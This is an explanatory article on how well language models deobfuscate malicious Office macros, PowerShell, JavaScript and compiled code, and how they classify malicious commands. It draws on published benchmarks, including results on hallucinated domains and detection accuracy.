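# AI-assisted malware analysis: how well language models interpret obfuscated macros and process telemetry

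## What do analysts look for in macros, command lines and endpoint logs?

Malware analysis examines what a piece of malicious software does, how it reached a machine, what harm it can cause and sometimes who made it. A company under attack needs the answers quickly, to decide which computers to disconnect and what to search for on the others. Security vendors need them continuously, because their products depend on descriptions of new malware. The resulting evidence-based knowledge about attackers, their tools and their targets is called threat intelligence. Much of the raw material is text that is hard to read, such as deliberately scrambled program code or logs with thousands of nearly identical lines. Large language models read both prose and code, so analysts now give them part of this work.

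The analysts who read macros, command lines and endpoint logs often work in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's computers. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. Junior analysts sort incoming alerts and discard false alarms, a second tier investigates the serious-looking ones, and the most experienced staff handle major incidents and hunt for intruders that no alert has caught. Alerts tend to arrive faster than analysts can read them, which is a large part of the appeal of using language models.

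### One document, from the inbox to the log

Suppose a bookkeeper at a furniture wholesaler receives an email with a Word document attached, apparently an overdue invoice. The document contains a macro, a small program written in Visual Basic for Applications (VBA). Most macros automate routine office tasks. MITRE's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020) describes VBA as event-driven, which means that opening a document can start the code. The page is part of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques that defenders use as a shared vocabulary. *Obfuscation-Resistant Feature Extraction for Macro-based Office Malware Detection* (Imperiale, Morana and Lo Re, April 2026) reports that macros can, among other things, write files, contact outside servers and run system commands, and that invoices are a common disguise.

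Before 2022, one click on "Enable content" would normally have run this macro. Office on Windows now blocks macros in files from the internet by default, a change that began to reach users in April 2022, according to Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office*. A user can still remove the block manually, and the bookkeeper does so to see the invoice.

The macro joins several fragments of text into an encoded command and passes it to PowerShell, the Windows command shell and scripting language, which administrators use as much as attackers do. The command downloads a second file from an unfamiliar domain, saves it in a temporary folder and runs it, while the bookkeeper sees an empty page.

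An analyst who arrives an hour later looks for different evidence in each item left behind. The email shows the sender, the time and the names of colleagues who received the same attachment. The analyst can use the document's hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, to search for copies elsewhere. The analyst checks the macro for whatever triggers the code, the Windows functions it calls, and the text its fragments form once joined. The command line can be more useful than the macro because it contains the instruction Windows received after the fragments were joined, although in this case a layer of encoding remains.

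Analysts also look at the process tree, a record of which program started which. At the wholesaler, Word started PowerShell, and PowerShell started a program nobody recognises. Word and PowerShell are both ordinary on an office computer, but Word seldom has a reason to start a command shell, so the chain is stronger evidence than any program in it. MITRE's *Behavioral Detection of Visual Basic Execution (VBS/VBA/VBScript)* (2025) bases its advice on such chains, in which an Office program starts a script host (a Windows program that runs scripts), which then starts PowerShell, opens a network connection or injects code into another process. The page leaves several settings to each organisation, including which hours count as unusual and how random a script's text must look to be suspicious.

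Analysts can build a process tree only if some program recorded the processes. Windows has a built-in event for each new process, but the event includes the command line only if an administrator has turned that option on, according to *Event ID 4688* by the monitoring vendor EventSentry. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that administrators install separately, records more. *Sysmon v15.15* (Russinovich and Garnier, 2024) documents about thirty event types, including new processes with their full command lines, new files, changes to the registry (the Windows settings database) and domain-name lookups. Sysmon also gives every process a unique identifier. Windows reuses its ordinary process numbers, so an analyst relying on them alone could put two unrelated programs in the same tree.

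Such records, collected from computers in use, are called endpoint telemetry, and they have gaps. Sysmon does not record network connections unless an administrator turns that option on, so the wholesaler's log may show the program that downloaded the file but not the download itself. Russinovich and Garnier also state that Sysmon does not interpret the events it records. Some events that look malicious may be routine. Malware authors change a file's creation date to cover their tracks, but many legitimate programs change it too.

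### Reading the code, or running it

Static analysis examines a file without running it. For the wholesaler's document, the usual first step is to run a macro extractor such as olevba, which is free and widely used. According to the tool's own page, decalage.info's *olevba*, it extracts the macro's source code, marks code that starts automatically, flags keywords common in malware, decodes strings hidden in a few familiar ways, and collects web addresses and file names. It also works on password-protected documents, because Office encrypts the content but leaves the macro code readable.

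Macro extraction usually succeeds. When Imperiale and colleagues ran the toolkit that includes olevba on a public collection containing 15,571 malicious Office documents, it recovered no macros from 168 of them, about 1%. They suspected damaged files, unsupported formats, unusual storage or heavy obfuscation. Even after a successful extraction, most of the analysis may remain. For example, a flagged keyword shows that a macro can start another program, but the analyst still has to find out which program and why.

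Obfuscation means rewriting code so that it does the same thing but is hard to read. Detection software that searches for a known piece of text will miss it if the text has been broken up, and human analysts lose hours working out what the code does. Imperiale and colleagues sort the methods by the part of the program they affect: the names and strings, the order in which the code runs (sometimes with added paths that never run), and the data, which may stay encoded until the program needs it. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2017) adds that attackers split a payload, the part of the malware that does the damage, across several files that look harmless separately. Obfuscation alone is weak evidence that code is malicious. The examples on the MITRE page include malware disguised with SmartAssembly, a commercial product that ordinary software firms buy to protect their code. Deobfuscation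 recovers the readable code or the hidden content, and it is one of the jobs analysts now give to language models.

Dynamic analysis runs the code and observes what it does. This is especially useful against obfuscated code, which has to undo much of its obfuscation before Windows can act on it. The Antimalware Scan Interface in Windows 10 and later takes advantage of this by letting security software inspect a command after the interpreter has processed it. Emulators imitate enough of a system to step through a script without the real one. Other tools run the macro in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. Imperiale and colleagues describe one such system, Oblivion, which records the values of a macro's variables and the functions it calls, and automatically clicks through the dialog boxes that malware authors insert to stall automatic analysis.

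A sandbox is a complete, isolated test machine on which malware can run freely, and a sandbox report records what the malware did. The US standards institute NIST, in its 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, judged that watching malware run is sometimes much faster and easier than examining an infected computer for traces. It recommended using a test machine that staff can reset to a clean copy afterwards. A sandbox report may show nothing suspicious even if the document is malicious. NIST noted that some malware detects a virtual machine and changes its behaviour. In the wholesaler's case, the domain might be offline by the time of the test, and then the second file would never arrive.

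Endpoint detection and response products collect telemetry from the computers people work at, compare it with rules and models of suspicious behaviour, and can isolate a machine. A second kind of system gathers logs from the whole organisation and looks for combinations that match a rule. Either could have raised an alert when Word started PowerShell. A language model usually receives an extracted macro, a sandbox report or an alert from tools of this kind, so its input lacks anything they missed, such as a macro the extractor failed to find.

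### Five questions that need different evidence

The wholesaler's director will ask what the thing is. Answering that means answering at least five separate questions, and an analyst who gets one right can still get another badly wrong.

Code alone may not show whether an action is malicious, because software updaters also download files and run them. The analyst needs to know what is normal at the company and whether somebody there authorised the action. NIST warns that no indicator, including an antivirus alert, is completely reliable, and asks incident handlers to confirm that malware is the cause. But if confirmation is slow, NIST advises that it is often better to respond as though the incident were malware and correct course later. If a macro turns out to be harmless, this approach could leave a bookkeeper without a computer for an afternoon.

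To work out what a macro or program does, analysts examine its code and the record of a run. The two can differ because a sandbox report covers only one run on one machine, and the code may contain branches that run only on a certain date or on a certain company's network.

*Which indicators does it yield?* An indicator of compromise is a concrete trace of an attack, such as a domain, a file hash or a file name, that other defenders can search for. Indicators must be copied exactly, because a domain with one wrong letter is useless or, worse, belongs to somebody else. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, arrange indicators in a "Pyramid of Pain" by how hard they are for an attacker to change. Hashes, at the bottom, are precise, but a trivial change to the file produces a new one. IP addresses and domains come next,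 and at the top are the attacker's tools and working methods, which are hard to change but identify an attack less precisely. A computer that contacts a known attack server may be infected, but the match doesn't prove it, because the server may be a hijacked machine that still does legitimate work for its owner.

*Which malware family is it?* A family is a set of samples that descend from the same code, so analysts identify it by comparing a sample with earlier ones. They write rules that describe a family's typical strings and code fragments, or search vendors' databases. NIST notes that the newest threats may be missing from those databases for hours or days, and that highly customised ones may never appear. In the wholesaler's case, the macro only fetches the second file, and the two may well come from different families. An analyst who has only the macro therefore cannot name the program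 that is now running on the bookkeeper's computer.

Analysts also try to work out who is behind the malware, which is called attribution. Most of the evidence for this lies outside the file, in the servers the attackers rented, their choice of victims and their earlier operations. Technique narrows the field very little, since MITRE's page on Visual Basic lists 46 groups that have used the language in some form. Shared code can also mislead. According to the same page, the Kerrdown malware can use a decoding function that an outside party had published, so two samples that share this function might come from unrelated programmers who copied it from the same source.

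The counts are smaller for the later questions. Paine and colleagues report that in January 2023 AlienVault, an open threat-intelligence community, held more than 5.4 million hashes of one common type, about 27,000 malware families and 631 groups.

### What a language model takes in and gives out

Software splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, before a language model receives it. The model calculates how probable each possible next token is, one is selected, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The input can be anything that can be written as text. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2025) includes source code, logs and the sequence of calls a program makes to its operating system. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle at once. GPT-2, from 2019, had a window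 of 1,024 tokens, so Imperiale and colleagues fed it macros one line at a time. The models of December 2026 accept far more, but a large company's logs for a single day still will not fit. A hallucination is plausible output with no basis in the input or in fact. Hallucinations follow fairly naturally from the method, because a model can generate a likely-looking domain name as easily as the one hidden in the macro. Developers try to limit them by letting the model consult outside documents, or by making it an agent, a model with access to tools, which could run a decoder instead of predicting its output.

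### Counting right and wrong answers

Testers can count the outcomes when a tool judges whether something is malicious. For example, a tool might examine 1,000 macros, 100 of which are malicious.

| | Flagged as malicious | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious macros | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless macros | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |

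The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of malicious items that the tool catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious, here 90 of 135, or 67%. An analyst notices precision first, since it determines how many alerts are a waste of time. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.77 in this example. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 94.5%, but this makes the tool look better than it is, because a tool that flagged nothing would score 90%.

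A high F1 can also be misleading. Imperiale and colleagues tested a small neural network, without any language model, on 15 simple statistics about each document's macros. It reached an F1 of 0.942 but wrongly flagged 89.5% of the harmless documents. (They label this figure only "FAR", but it agrees with their other scores if it is the false positive rate.) The F1 could still be high because 89% of the documents in their collection were malicious. A program that called every file there malicious would have an F1 of about 0.94. In real office email, most documents are harmless, and when attacks are rare, even a small false positive rate can leave an analyst with mostly false alarms.

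## Can a language model recover what an obfuscated macro or script does?

Language models can often recover the hidden content of a lightly obfuscated script, but they make too many errors for an analyst to copy the result unchecked. They do much worse when several kinds of obfuscation overlap, and in one test from May 2026 they failed almost completely when the testers encrypted the content. Nearly all of this evidence comes from scripts and compiled programs rather than macros, because conventional software usually processes a macro before a model reads anything.

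### From the document to the model

*Assessing LLMs in Malicious Code Deobfuscation of Real-world Malware Campaigns* (Patsakis, Casino and Lykousas, 2024) describes such a pipeline for Emotet, a malware operation that spread through spam emails with Office documents attached. Police from several countries disrupted Emotet in early 2021, but it returned months later.

The pipeline starts on an isolated Linux machine, where a program called ViperMonkey extracts the document's VBA code and emulates it to find the command that the macro would have launched. In Emotet's documents, this command was a PowerShell script in Base64, a standard encoding that represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 has no key, so an ordinary decoder turns it back into text. The decoded script is still hard to read because its strings are split up, its variable names are random and some of its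 lines do nothing. The language model receives the script only after this decoding, and its task is to return the web addresses inside.

The conventional stages need so little computing power that an ordinary PC processed more than 30,000 documents in one day. But ViperMonkey handled all the VBA, so the scores that Patsakis and colleagues report measure how well models read PowerShell.

A harmless script might join the pieces "gar", "den#", "ch" and "air", then replace the hash sign with a space. PowerShell always produces "garden chair" when it runs this script. A language model that only reads the script has to predict the result, and with four pieces it will nearly always be right. But an Emotet script can contain hundreds of pieces and several rounds of replacement, and if the model drops a piece, the error may not be visible in the result. Without "ch", for example, the phrase becomes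 "garden air", which still looks like something a person might have written.

In *CASCADE*, Google engineers Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues (2025) report an error of this kind in a much newer model. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to deobfuscate a program that prints "world hello". The model's output was "hello world", even though its reasoning had already reached the right order. They suspect this happened because "hello world" is far more common in the training data.

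### Letting PowerShell do the joining

The alternative is to run the script, or parts of it, and record what PowerShell computes. Two research tools, PowerDrive (2019) and PowerPeeler (2024), work this way. PowerDrive replaces the command that would execute a piece of hidden text with one that prints it, and repeats this for each layer. PowerPeeler follows the script as it runs and writes each computed value back into the code where it came from. The recovered strings are exact because PowerShell produced them. As with any dynamic analysis, code that did not run may stay hidden.

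A sandbox can miss some of the download addresses in an Emotet script. Each script held 6.6 addresses on average, mostly on hacked WordPress sites, and tried them in turn until one delivered a large enough file. If the first site was still up, a sandbox would record only that address, but defenders need all of them to shut down the whole network of sites. Patsakis and colleagues give this as a reason for reading the code. It is a good argument against relying on a sandbox's connection log, but a weaker one against tools like PowerPeeler, since the script assembles the full list before it makes its first connection.

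Language models do have the advantage of not needing a rule for each new variation of a script. When Emotet's scripts changed during the campaign, conventional extraction tools missed some domains until somebody patched the tools by hand. Patsakis and colleagues propose running a language model alongside the conventional deobfuscator to fill in what the deobfuscator misses.

### Two thousand Emotet scripts

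Patsakis and colleagues had a limited budget for paid models, so they drew 2,000 scripts at random, about 5% of the campaign by their estimate. The scripts contained 2,869 different URLs on 2,512 domains. They tested four models that were current in early 2024. GPT-4 (November 2023 version) and Gemini Pro ran in the cloud, while Code Llama and Mixtral ran on local hardware, which analysts may prefer because it avoids sending evidence to an outside provider.

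The testers scored the URLs instead of asking for a summary, since a model could write a plausible summary without decoding much. They gave the model considerable help in the prompt, which they refined by trial and error. They told it to join neighbouring pieces and carry out the replacements, and that the addresses sat in one long string, separated by the same character. An analyst facing an unfamiliar script would not know all this in advance.

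| Model | URLs recovered | Domains recovered | Invented domains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 69.56% | 88.78% | 1,013 |
| Gemini Pro | 36.84% | 54.14% | 4,024 |
| Code Llama | 22.13% | 35.56% | 5,656 |
| Mixtral | 11.59% | 30.28% | 9,415 |

The domain scores are higher because a model can get the domain right and still garble the rest of the URL. The domain is enough for some purposes, but most of these domains belonged to innocent site owners, who would need the full URL to find and delete the malicious file.

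An analyst usually wants every URL in a script, and GPT-4's 69.56% doesn't measure how often it recovers the complete list. If a script contains six URLs and the errors are independent, the chance of recovering all six is 0.6956 to the sixth power, or about 11%. The errors are probably not independent, because all the addresses in a script come from the same long string and one failed replacement can spoil the whole list. The failures would then be concentrated in fewer scripts. If GPT-4 recovered either all or none of the URLs in each script, about 70% of the lists would be complete. The true share is probably between 11% and 70%.

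An analyst with many scripts is better off because the same URLs recur across them. At an average of 6.6 addresses each, 2,000 scripts contain about 13,200 addresses but only 2,869 different URLs. The average URL therefore appears in four or five scripts, so if the model misses it in one, it may find it in another.

### Domains that never existed in the script

Analyzing more scripts also produces more invented domains, which are a bigger problem than missed ones. Mixtral produced 9,415 domains that were not in the scripts, nearly four times the 2,512 real ones, and GPT-4 produced 1,013. If the counts of invented domains include each domain only once, as the count of real ones does, GPT-4 returned about 2,230 real domains and its precision was roughly 69%, compared with about 7% for Mixtral.

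Many of the invented domains resembled the real ones. For example, a model might return "gardenchairs" for "gardenchairshop". Patsakis and colleagues interpret these as partial deobfuscation, with the model guessing the rest. Code Llama often returned dummy addresses like those in programming manuals, perhaps because it recognised the typical form of a WordPress address. Gemini Pro sometimes returned YouTube and Facebook. The models rarely invented the same domains. No domain was among the twenty most frequent for all four models, and GPT-4 and Gemini Pro had only one in common.

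A person would easily spot YouTube as an error, but threat-intelligence systems often turn extracted domains into blocking rules automatically. Patsakis and colleagues warn that an invented domain probably comes from the training data and so is likely to be a well-known, harmless site. Blocking it would cut employees off from that site and leave the malicious one reachable. They add that a model that can invent a domain may also make up what a piece of code does when it cannot follow it, which could lead to false claims about the malware and perhaps to a false attribution. They would rather have a model admit that it cannot do the task.

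They also tried a second obfuscation tool on fewer scripts, and all four models recovered the strings. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the tool barely disguised the strings and the models needed several prompts to handle the scripts, which exceeded their input limits.

### No equivalent test for macros

No published test appears to score language models on recovering hidden content from VBA. The closest is *Detection of Malicious Office Open Documents (OOXML) Using Large Language Models* (2025), which gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the extracted contents of Office files, including macros. But it scored whether the model could tell malicious files from harmless ones, which the next section covers. A model can do that without decoding any strings, because scrambled text and code that starts automatically are suspicious enough.

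Conclusions about macros have to be drawn from work on other languages. VBA and PowerShell programmers join and replace strings in similar ways, so a model that handles one language should handle the other reasonably well. However, a macro can also take text from elsewhere in the document, such as a text box, and a model that receives only the macro would lack that text. Nobody has measured how much this impairs the model's interpretation in practice.

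### Readable JavaScript, and JavaScript that still works

The evidence is better for JavaScript, the main programming language of websites, because testers can run the recovered program. *JsDeObsBench* (Chen, Jin and Lin, 2025) started with 1,298 solutions to programming exercises, each with known inputs and correct outputs. The researchers obfuscated these in seven ways and in combinations, producing 36,260 programs, then asked six language models to make them readable. A recovered program passed only if it produced the correct outputs.

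They added 4,515 obfuscated malicious scripts. No correct outputs exist for these, so they ran each script before and after deobfuscation and compared what it did, such as writing files, changing the registry and requesting web pages. The table gives the results for three of the models and two conventional tools.

| | Ordinary programs that still worked | Ordinary programs: reduction in length | Malware that still behaved the same |
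|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 38% | 8% |
| Codestral | 84% | 36% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 64% | 27% | 25% |
| JS-deobfuscator (conventional) | 84% | 2% | 84% |
| Synchrony (conventional) | 84% | 22% | 86% |

The August 2024 version of GPT-4o beat both conventional tools on ordinary programs. On malware, no model exceeded 25%, while the tools did as well as before. GPT-4o scored 8%, partly because its safety filter rejected many of the malicious scripts, but this does not explain the other models' low scores. Chen and colleagues found that many of the malicious scripts were already obfuscated when they collected them, so the models had an extra layer of obfuscation to undo.

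The comparison somewhat favours the conventional tools, because a tool that returned every script unchanged would always pass the behaviour test without being useful. JS-deobfuscator came fairly close to this, shortening ordinary programs by 2% and malware by 8%. Codestral halved the length of the malware and gave variables sensible names, while Synchrony left the meaningless ones in place. An analyst who needs a rough idea of a script may well prefer the Codestral version, but should not rely on its details. In one of the errors Chen and colleagues describe, the model produced tidy code that ran without errors but joined three pieces of input in a different order from the original program.

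The language models and the conventional tools all did worse when the obfuscation techniques were combined. With six techniques, GPT-4o still produced a working program in about 20% of cases, while the other models averaged 2%. With all seven, the conventional tools also failed on almost every program.

The Google system targets Obfuscator.IO, which Jiang and colleagues describe as the JavaScript obfuscator malware developers use most. This tool moves a program's strings into a table and replaces each with a call to a function that looks it up. Gemini only identifies the table and its lookup functions, rather than writing the recovered code. A separate check then confirms that they depend on each other in the expected way. The system runs the functions in a sandbox to get the actual strings, and a compiler puts them back into the code.

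Pointing to the relevant code is much easier than decoding it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and inexpensive model, did it correctly in 99.56% of the cases where it gave an answer. The whole system recovered an average of 945 strings per file in a little over two seconds. Jiang and colleagues also report a success rate of 98.93%, but this counts runs that finished within a minute without crashing and does not verify the strings. They argue for dividing the work because a single file can require hundreds of exact calculations, and being off by one in any of them can reverse what the program does. Google already uses the system to look for malicious JavaScript, though so far it handles only strings, and only those from this one obfuscator.

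Strings remain in an obfuscated program in some form, and a conventional tool can recover them as they were, but obfuscation usually destroys the original variable names. A model that replaces a random label with "customerList" is therefore guessing. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Claude Opus 4.6, notes that such names may come from the decoded strings, the model's training data or both. They make code easier to read but are poor evidence of what its author intended.

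### When the second file is a compiled program

The macro at the furniture wholesaler downloaded a second file, which in a real case is often a compiled program. Compilation removes most names and comments, even before any obfuscation. Analysts can read the processor's instructions one by one in assembly language, or use a decompiler to reconstruct something closer to ordinary code. This reconstruction, called pseudocode, is easier to read but will not run.

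Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025), in *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, tested eight commercial models on assembly code in March 2025. Their test program was a single function of about fifteen lines that picks one of four formulas based on the remainder when its input is divided by four. They applied three obfuscation techniques, separately and then together, and rated how much help each model needed, from 0 (none) to 5 (so wrong that an expert would have to start over).

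The better models could manage each technique when it was used alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered the function without help when fake branches were the only disguise, and needed at most a few corrections for each of the other two techniques. GPT-4o needed extensive expert help with the fake branches. These depended on a condition that checked whether the product of a whole number and the number just below it was even, which is always true because one of the two numbers must be even. GPT-4o treated the condition as if it could fail, and its final version kept the fake branch and replaced the real calculation with an empty placeholder.

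No model coped with all three techniques together. Five reached level 5 and three produced nothing useful. The test used only one short function and did not measure success rates over many attempts. All three testers work for Promon, which sells protection against this sort of analysis. Still, the pattern agrees with the JavaScript results. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Prompts that explain step by step why a condition is always true helped the models remove more fake branches, but all of them still hallucinated to some degree and did worse as the number of branches and layers grew.

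*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) is much larger, with nine language models, six techniques and up to six of them at a time. Its main score needs some care. Pseudocode does not run, so the testers could not check whether the recovered version does the same thing as the original. They measured similarity instead:

similarity = 0.55 × A + 0.45 × B

A compares the two versions as a whole, using numerical summaries that a small language model computes from the code. B is the number of specific features the versions share, such as the functions they call and the values they return, divided by the number that appear in either version. If each version has four features and they share three, B is 3/5, or 0.6.

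DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before answering, scored 62.89% on code obfuscated with six techniques combined. ChatDEOB, a much smaller model trained specifically for deobfuscation, scored 58.30%, although it had led with 78.24% when there was only one technique to undo. The scores measure how closely code resembles the original, so DeepSeek-R1's result does not mean that it recovered 63% of the program's logic. Obfuscated code scores between 61% and 86% before any model has touched it, depending on the technique. For one technique, which swaps instructions for equivalent ones, the untouched code scored 86% and DeepSeek-R1's version 82%, so by this measure the model moved the code further from the original, even though it made the code easier to read.

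The test also included 500 functions from real malware, which the testers recompiled with added obfuscation. DeepSeek-R1 cut the estimated effort of reading them by about 60% but often lost the meaning of heavily disguised arithmetic. ChatDEOB preserved the meaning best. Unlike the JavaScript tools in the test by Chen and colleagues, two conventional tools did badly on variations their rules did not cover. Neither result shows whether models or conventional tools are better in general, because a tool's performance depends so much on whether its developers anticipated the obfuscation.

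The scores for compiled code come from models released by May 2025. Models in use in December 2026 are much better at programming and would presumably score higher on all these tests. They can also use tools, which matters most for the next problem.

### Encrypted content and missing parts

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026) hid an IP address in each of 336 harmless JavaScript programs and disguised it in twelve ways. They asked five models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, whether each program contained an address and, if so, which one. Four of the five detected the address in nearly every program when the disguise was Base64, meaningless names, useless extra code or a scrambled structure. When they encrypted the address, detection fell to almost zero for all five models.

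The program contained both the key and the decryption routine, so anyone could have recovered the address by running the routine. One of the two encryption methods, AES, involves many rounds of calculation, which a model unsurprisingly cannot do without writing out the steps. Failure on the other, XOR, is harder to explain, because the method is far simpler and an IP address has at most fifteen characters. Part of the failure may be due to the prompt, which asked only for a yes, a no or a "don't know", plus the address. This left the models no room to work through the characters in writing, as newer reasoning models would.

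Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a wrong address in 4.8% of all queries, probably because it made small decoding errors in programs it could read and reported the results with no sign of doubt. It said "yes" in 38.5% of its queries, which is almost exactly the share of programs without encryption (five of the thirteen versions of each program, counting the undisguised one). Morales and colleagues, who found a single private network address 206 times across the models' answers, suggest instead that a model falls back on a typical-looking address when it cannot decode the real one. Their totals fit that explanation less well. An analyst who distrusted Gemini only on encrypted code would have missed these errors.

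A model with access to tools can leave the arithmetic to a computer. An analyst at the German antivirus company G DATA (2026) connected GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to two virtual machines, one for static analysis and one running Windows offline with a debugger, where malware can run. With this setup, a model can find the decryption routine, run it and read the output. It can still choose the wrong routine or misreport the result, but the analyst can compare its answer with the actual output.

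Neither approach can recover content that is not in the file. If the decryption key is on the attacker's server, the script contains only the request for it. The same is true of a program that the script downloads later, such as the wholesaler's second file. If an analyst runs the macro again, the server might not respond or might deliver a different file, so the best chance of recovering the original is the copy on the bookkeeper's computer.

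## Can models tell malicious macros and commands from harmless ones?

A detector can flag a macro as suspicious without recovering its hidden content. One way is to ask a language model for a verdict, as in the 2025 test of Office files with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers also record the probability that a language model assigns to each token of the macro. A simpler program then combines this measurement with others to classify the file, and the language model writes no explanation.

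### Perplexity

The usual measurement is perplexity, which is low if the model predicts a text well and high if it predicts it badly. For a text of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, Imperiale and colleagues give the standard formula, where P is the probability the model assigned to each token given the ones before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ln P(t₁) + ln P(t₂ | t₁) + … + ln P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)] )

The table shows invented probabilities for the five tokens in a harmless line of code that adds tax to a price, before and after a program replaces the line's three names with random letters.

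| | total | = | price | + | tax |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original names | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Random names | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

The probabilities in the first row multiply to 1 in 100,000. Perplexity is the fifth root of 100,000, which is 10. On average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among ten equally likely candidates. With random names, the perplexity is about 400, although the line still does the same thing. Because the formula averages over the tokens, a text does not score higher just for being long.

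People tend to write simple, repetitive code, according to *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), so a model trained on a lot of code predicts most of it easily. Obfuscation breaks these habits, some kinds more than others. In one test in *CodeCipher* (2024), renaming variables and functions raised the perplexity of code from 6.52 to 17.79, while adding branches that never run raised it only to 8.14.

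Harmless code can also have high perplexity. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects and found high perplexity in shell scripts, the kind administrators write, and low perplexity in Java. Comments raised the score slightly, and the choice of model also affected it. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) examined 8,296 bug fixes and found that faulty code was significantly less predictable. A bookkeeper's clumsy but harmless macro might therefore score higher than a neatly written one that deletes files.

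### GPT-2 for the uncertain macros

Imperiale and colleagues use perplexity only when a method that needs less computation gives a low-confidence result. Their collection held 14,754 malicious and 1,877 harmless documents with readable macros. For each document, the first stage computes fifteen statistics, such as the length of the longest line, the number of strings joined in one procedure (a named block of code) and the frequency of suspicious keywords. A classifier trained on these statistics then labels the document malicious or harmless, with a confidence between 50% and 100%.

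If the confidence is below a chosen threshold, the second stage adds five features. Two come from GPT-2, which scores the macro line by line. The software averages the scores and compares them with typical values from a separate 5% of the documents. The other three measure how much of the macro consists of comments, because an attacker can add comments to distort the statistics. A second classifier then decides using all twenty features. Imperiale and colleagues chose GPT-2 because it is freely available and needs little computing power. They doubted that a newer model would be worth the extra resources, but did not test one.

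The study's best first-stage classifier, a random forest that combines the votes of 100 decision trees, was 96.0% accurate. The majority-class baseline, which calls every document malicious because that is the most common answer, was 88.7% accurate. The small neural network with the misleadingly high F1 was barely better, at 89.2%. Despite its higher accuracy, the random forest wrongly flagged 23.7% of the harmless documents.

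The errors were concentrated where the confidence was low:

| Random forest's confidence | Test documents | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50–60% | 80 | 48.7% |
| 60–70% | 86 | 59.3% |
| 70–80% | 153 | 71.2% |
| 80–90% | 299 | 87.3% |
| 90–100% | 4,128 | 99.2% |

In the least confident group, the added features raised accuracy from 48.7% to 71.2% and cut the false positive rate from 48% to 30%. This group contains only 80 of the 4,746 documents, so correct verdicts rose by 18, from 39 to 57. The published rates imply that 50 of the 80 documents were harmless, so calling every document harmless would have given seven fewer correct verdicts than the full system. With so few documents, some of that seven-document difference could be luck.

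GPT-2 accounts for less than half of the 18. Imperiale and colleagues also tried a version that replaces GPT-2 with a simple count of how much of the macro's text looks like ordinary words, and it classified 50 documents correctly. Extraction took an average of 1.2 seconds per document with this method and 9.6 seconds with GPT-2. The extra time matters little if the system runs GPT-2 on only 80 documents, which would take about 13 minutes, compared with nearly 13 hours for the whole test set.

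Perplexity alone was of little use. A classifier that used only the two GPT-2 features wrongly flagged 47 of the 50 harmless documents in the group. Combining these features with the original statistics raised overall accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. Higher thresholds sent more documents to the second stage but did not produce more correct verdicts.

### When administrators and attackers type the same command

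Command lines are much shorter than macros, so a detector has less to work with. In *Detecting Malicious PowerShell Commands using Deep Neural Networks*, Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2018) trained several detectors, including neural networks that read a command character by character. Their data included 60,098 harmless commands from Microsoft's network and 5,819 commands that known malware had run in a sandbox. For the final test, Microsoft's security experts supplied another 471 malicious commands.

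Hendler and colleagues compared the detectors at fixed false positive rates. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless commands, a detector based on three-character sequences caught 98% of the sandbox commands but only 83% of the experts' commands. Combining it with a neural network raised detection of the experts' commands to 89%. These commands were probably harder to detect because they had a different origin, and some may have come from malware that was missing from the training data. Encoding alone doesn't show that a command is malicious, since it also appeared in 1,655 of the harmless commands.

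Some attackers avoid suspicious-looking commands and use the tools already installed on the computer, a practice known as living off the land. According to joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) and its partners, these tools have trusted digital signatures, and their misuse leaves few of the usual indicators of compromise. For example, an administrator may copy the database of employee accounts before upgrading a server, and an intruder may copy it to steal the passwords. If both type the same command, a detector that reads only the command must give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them. The analyst has to find out who ran it, on which computer, and whether anyone had planned an upgrade. CISA therefore recommends keeping a record of what is normal on the network, called a baseline. It found that many organisations have none, partly because security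 staff work separately from the administrators who could tell them what is normal.

*SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 50 commands from public reports on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign, matched with 50 harmless commands that used the same tools. BERT, an older language model that represents text as numbers rather than writing it, had scored 99.29% on ordinary validation data but caught only 58% of the Volt Typhoon commands. A simpler detector based on word frequencies had reached 98.72% accuracy on validation data but caught only half of them.

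The validation scores were high partly because 93.8% of the commands in the main collection were harmless. One earlier detector, LOLWTC, had a validation accuracy of 93.83%, almost exactly what a program that never raised an alarm would get. On the balanced set it scored 52%, about the same as random guessing.

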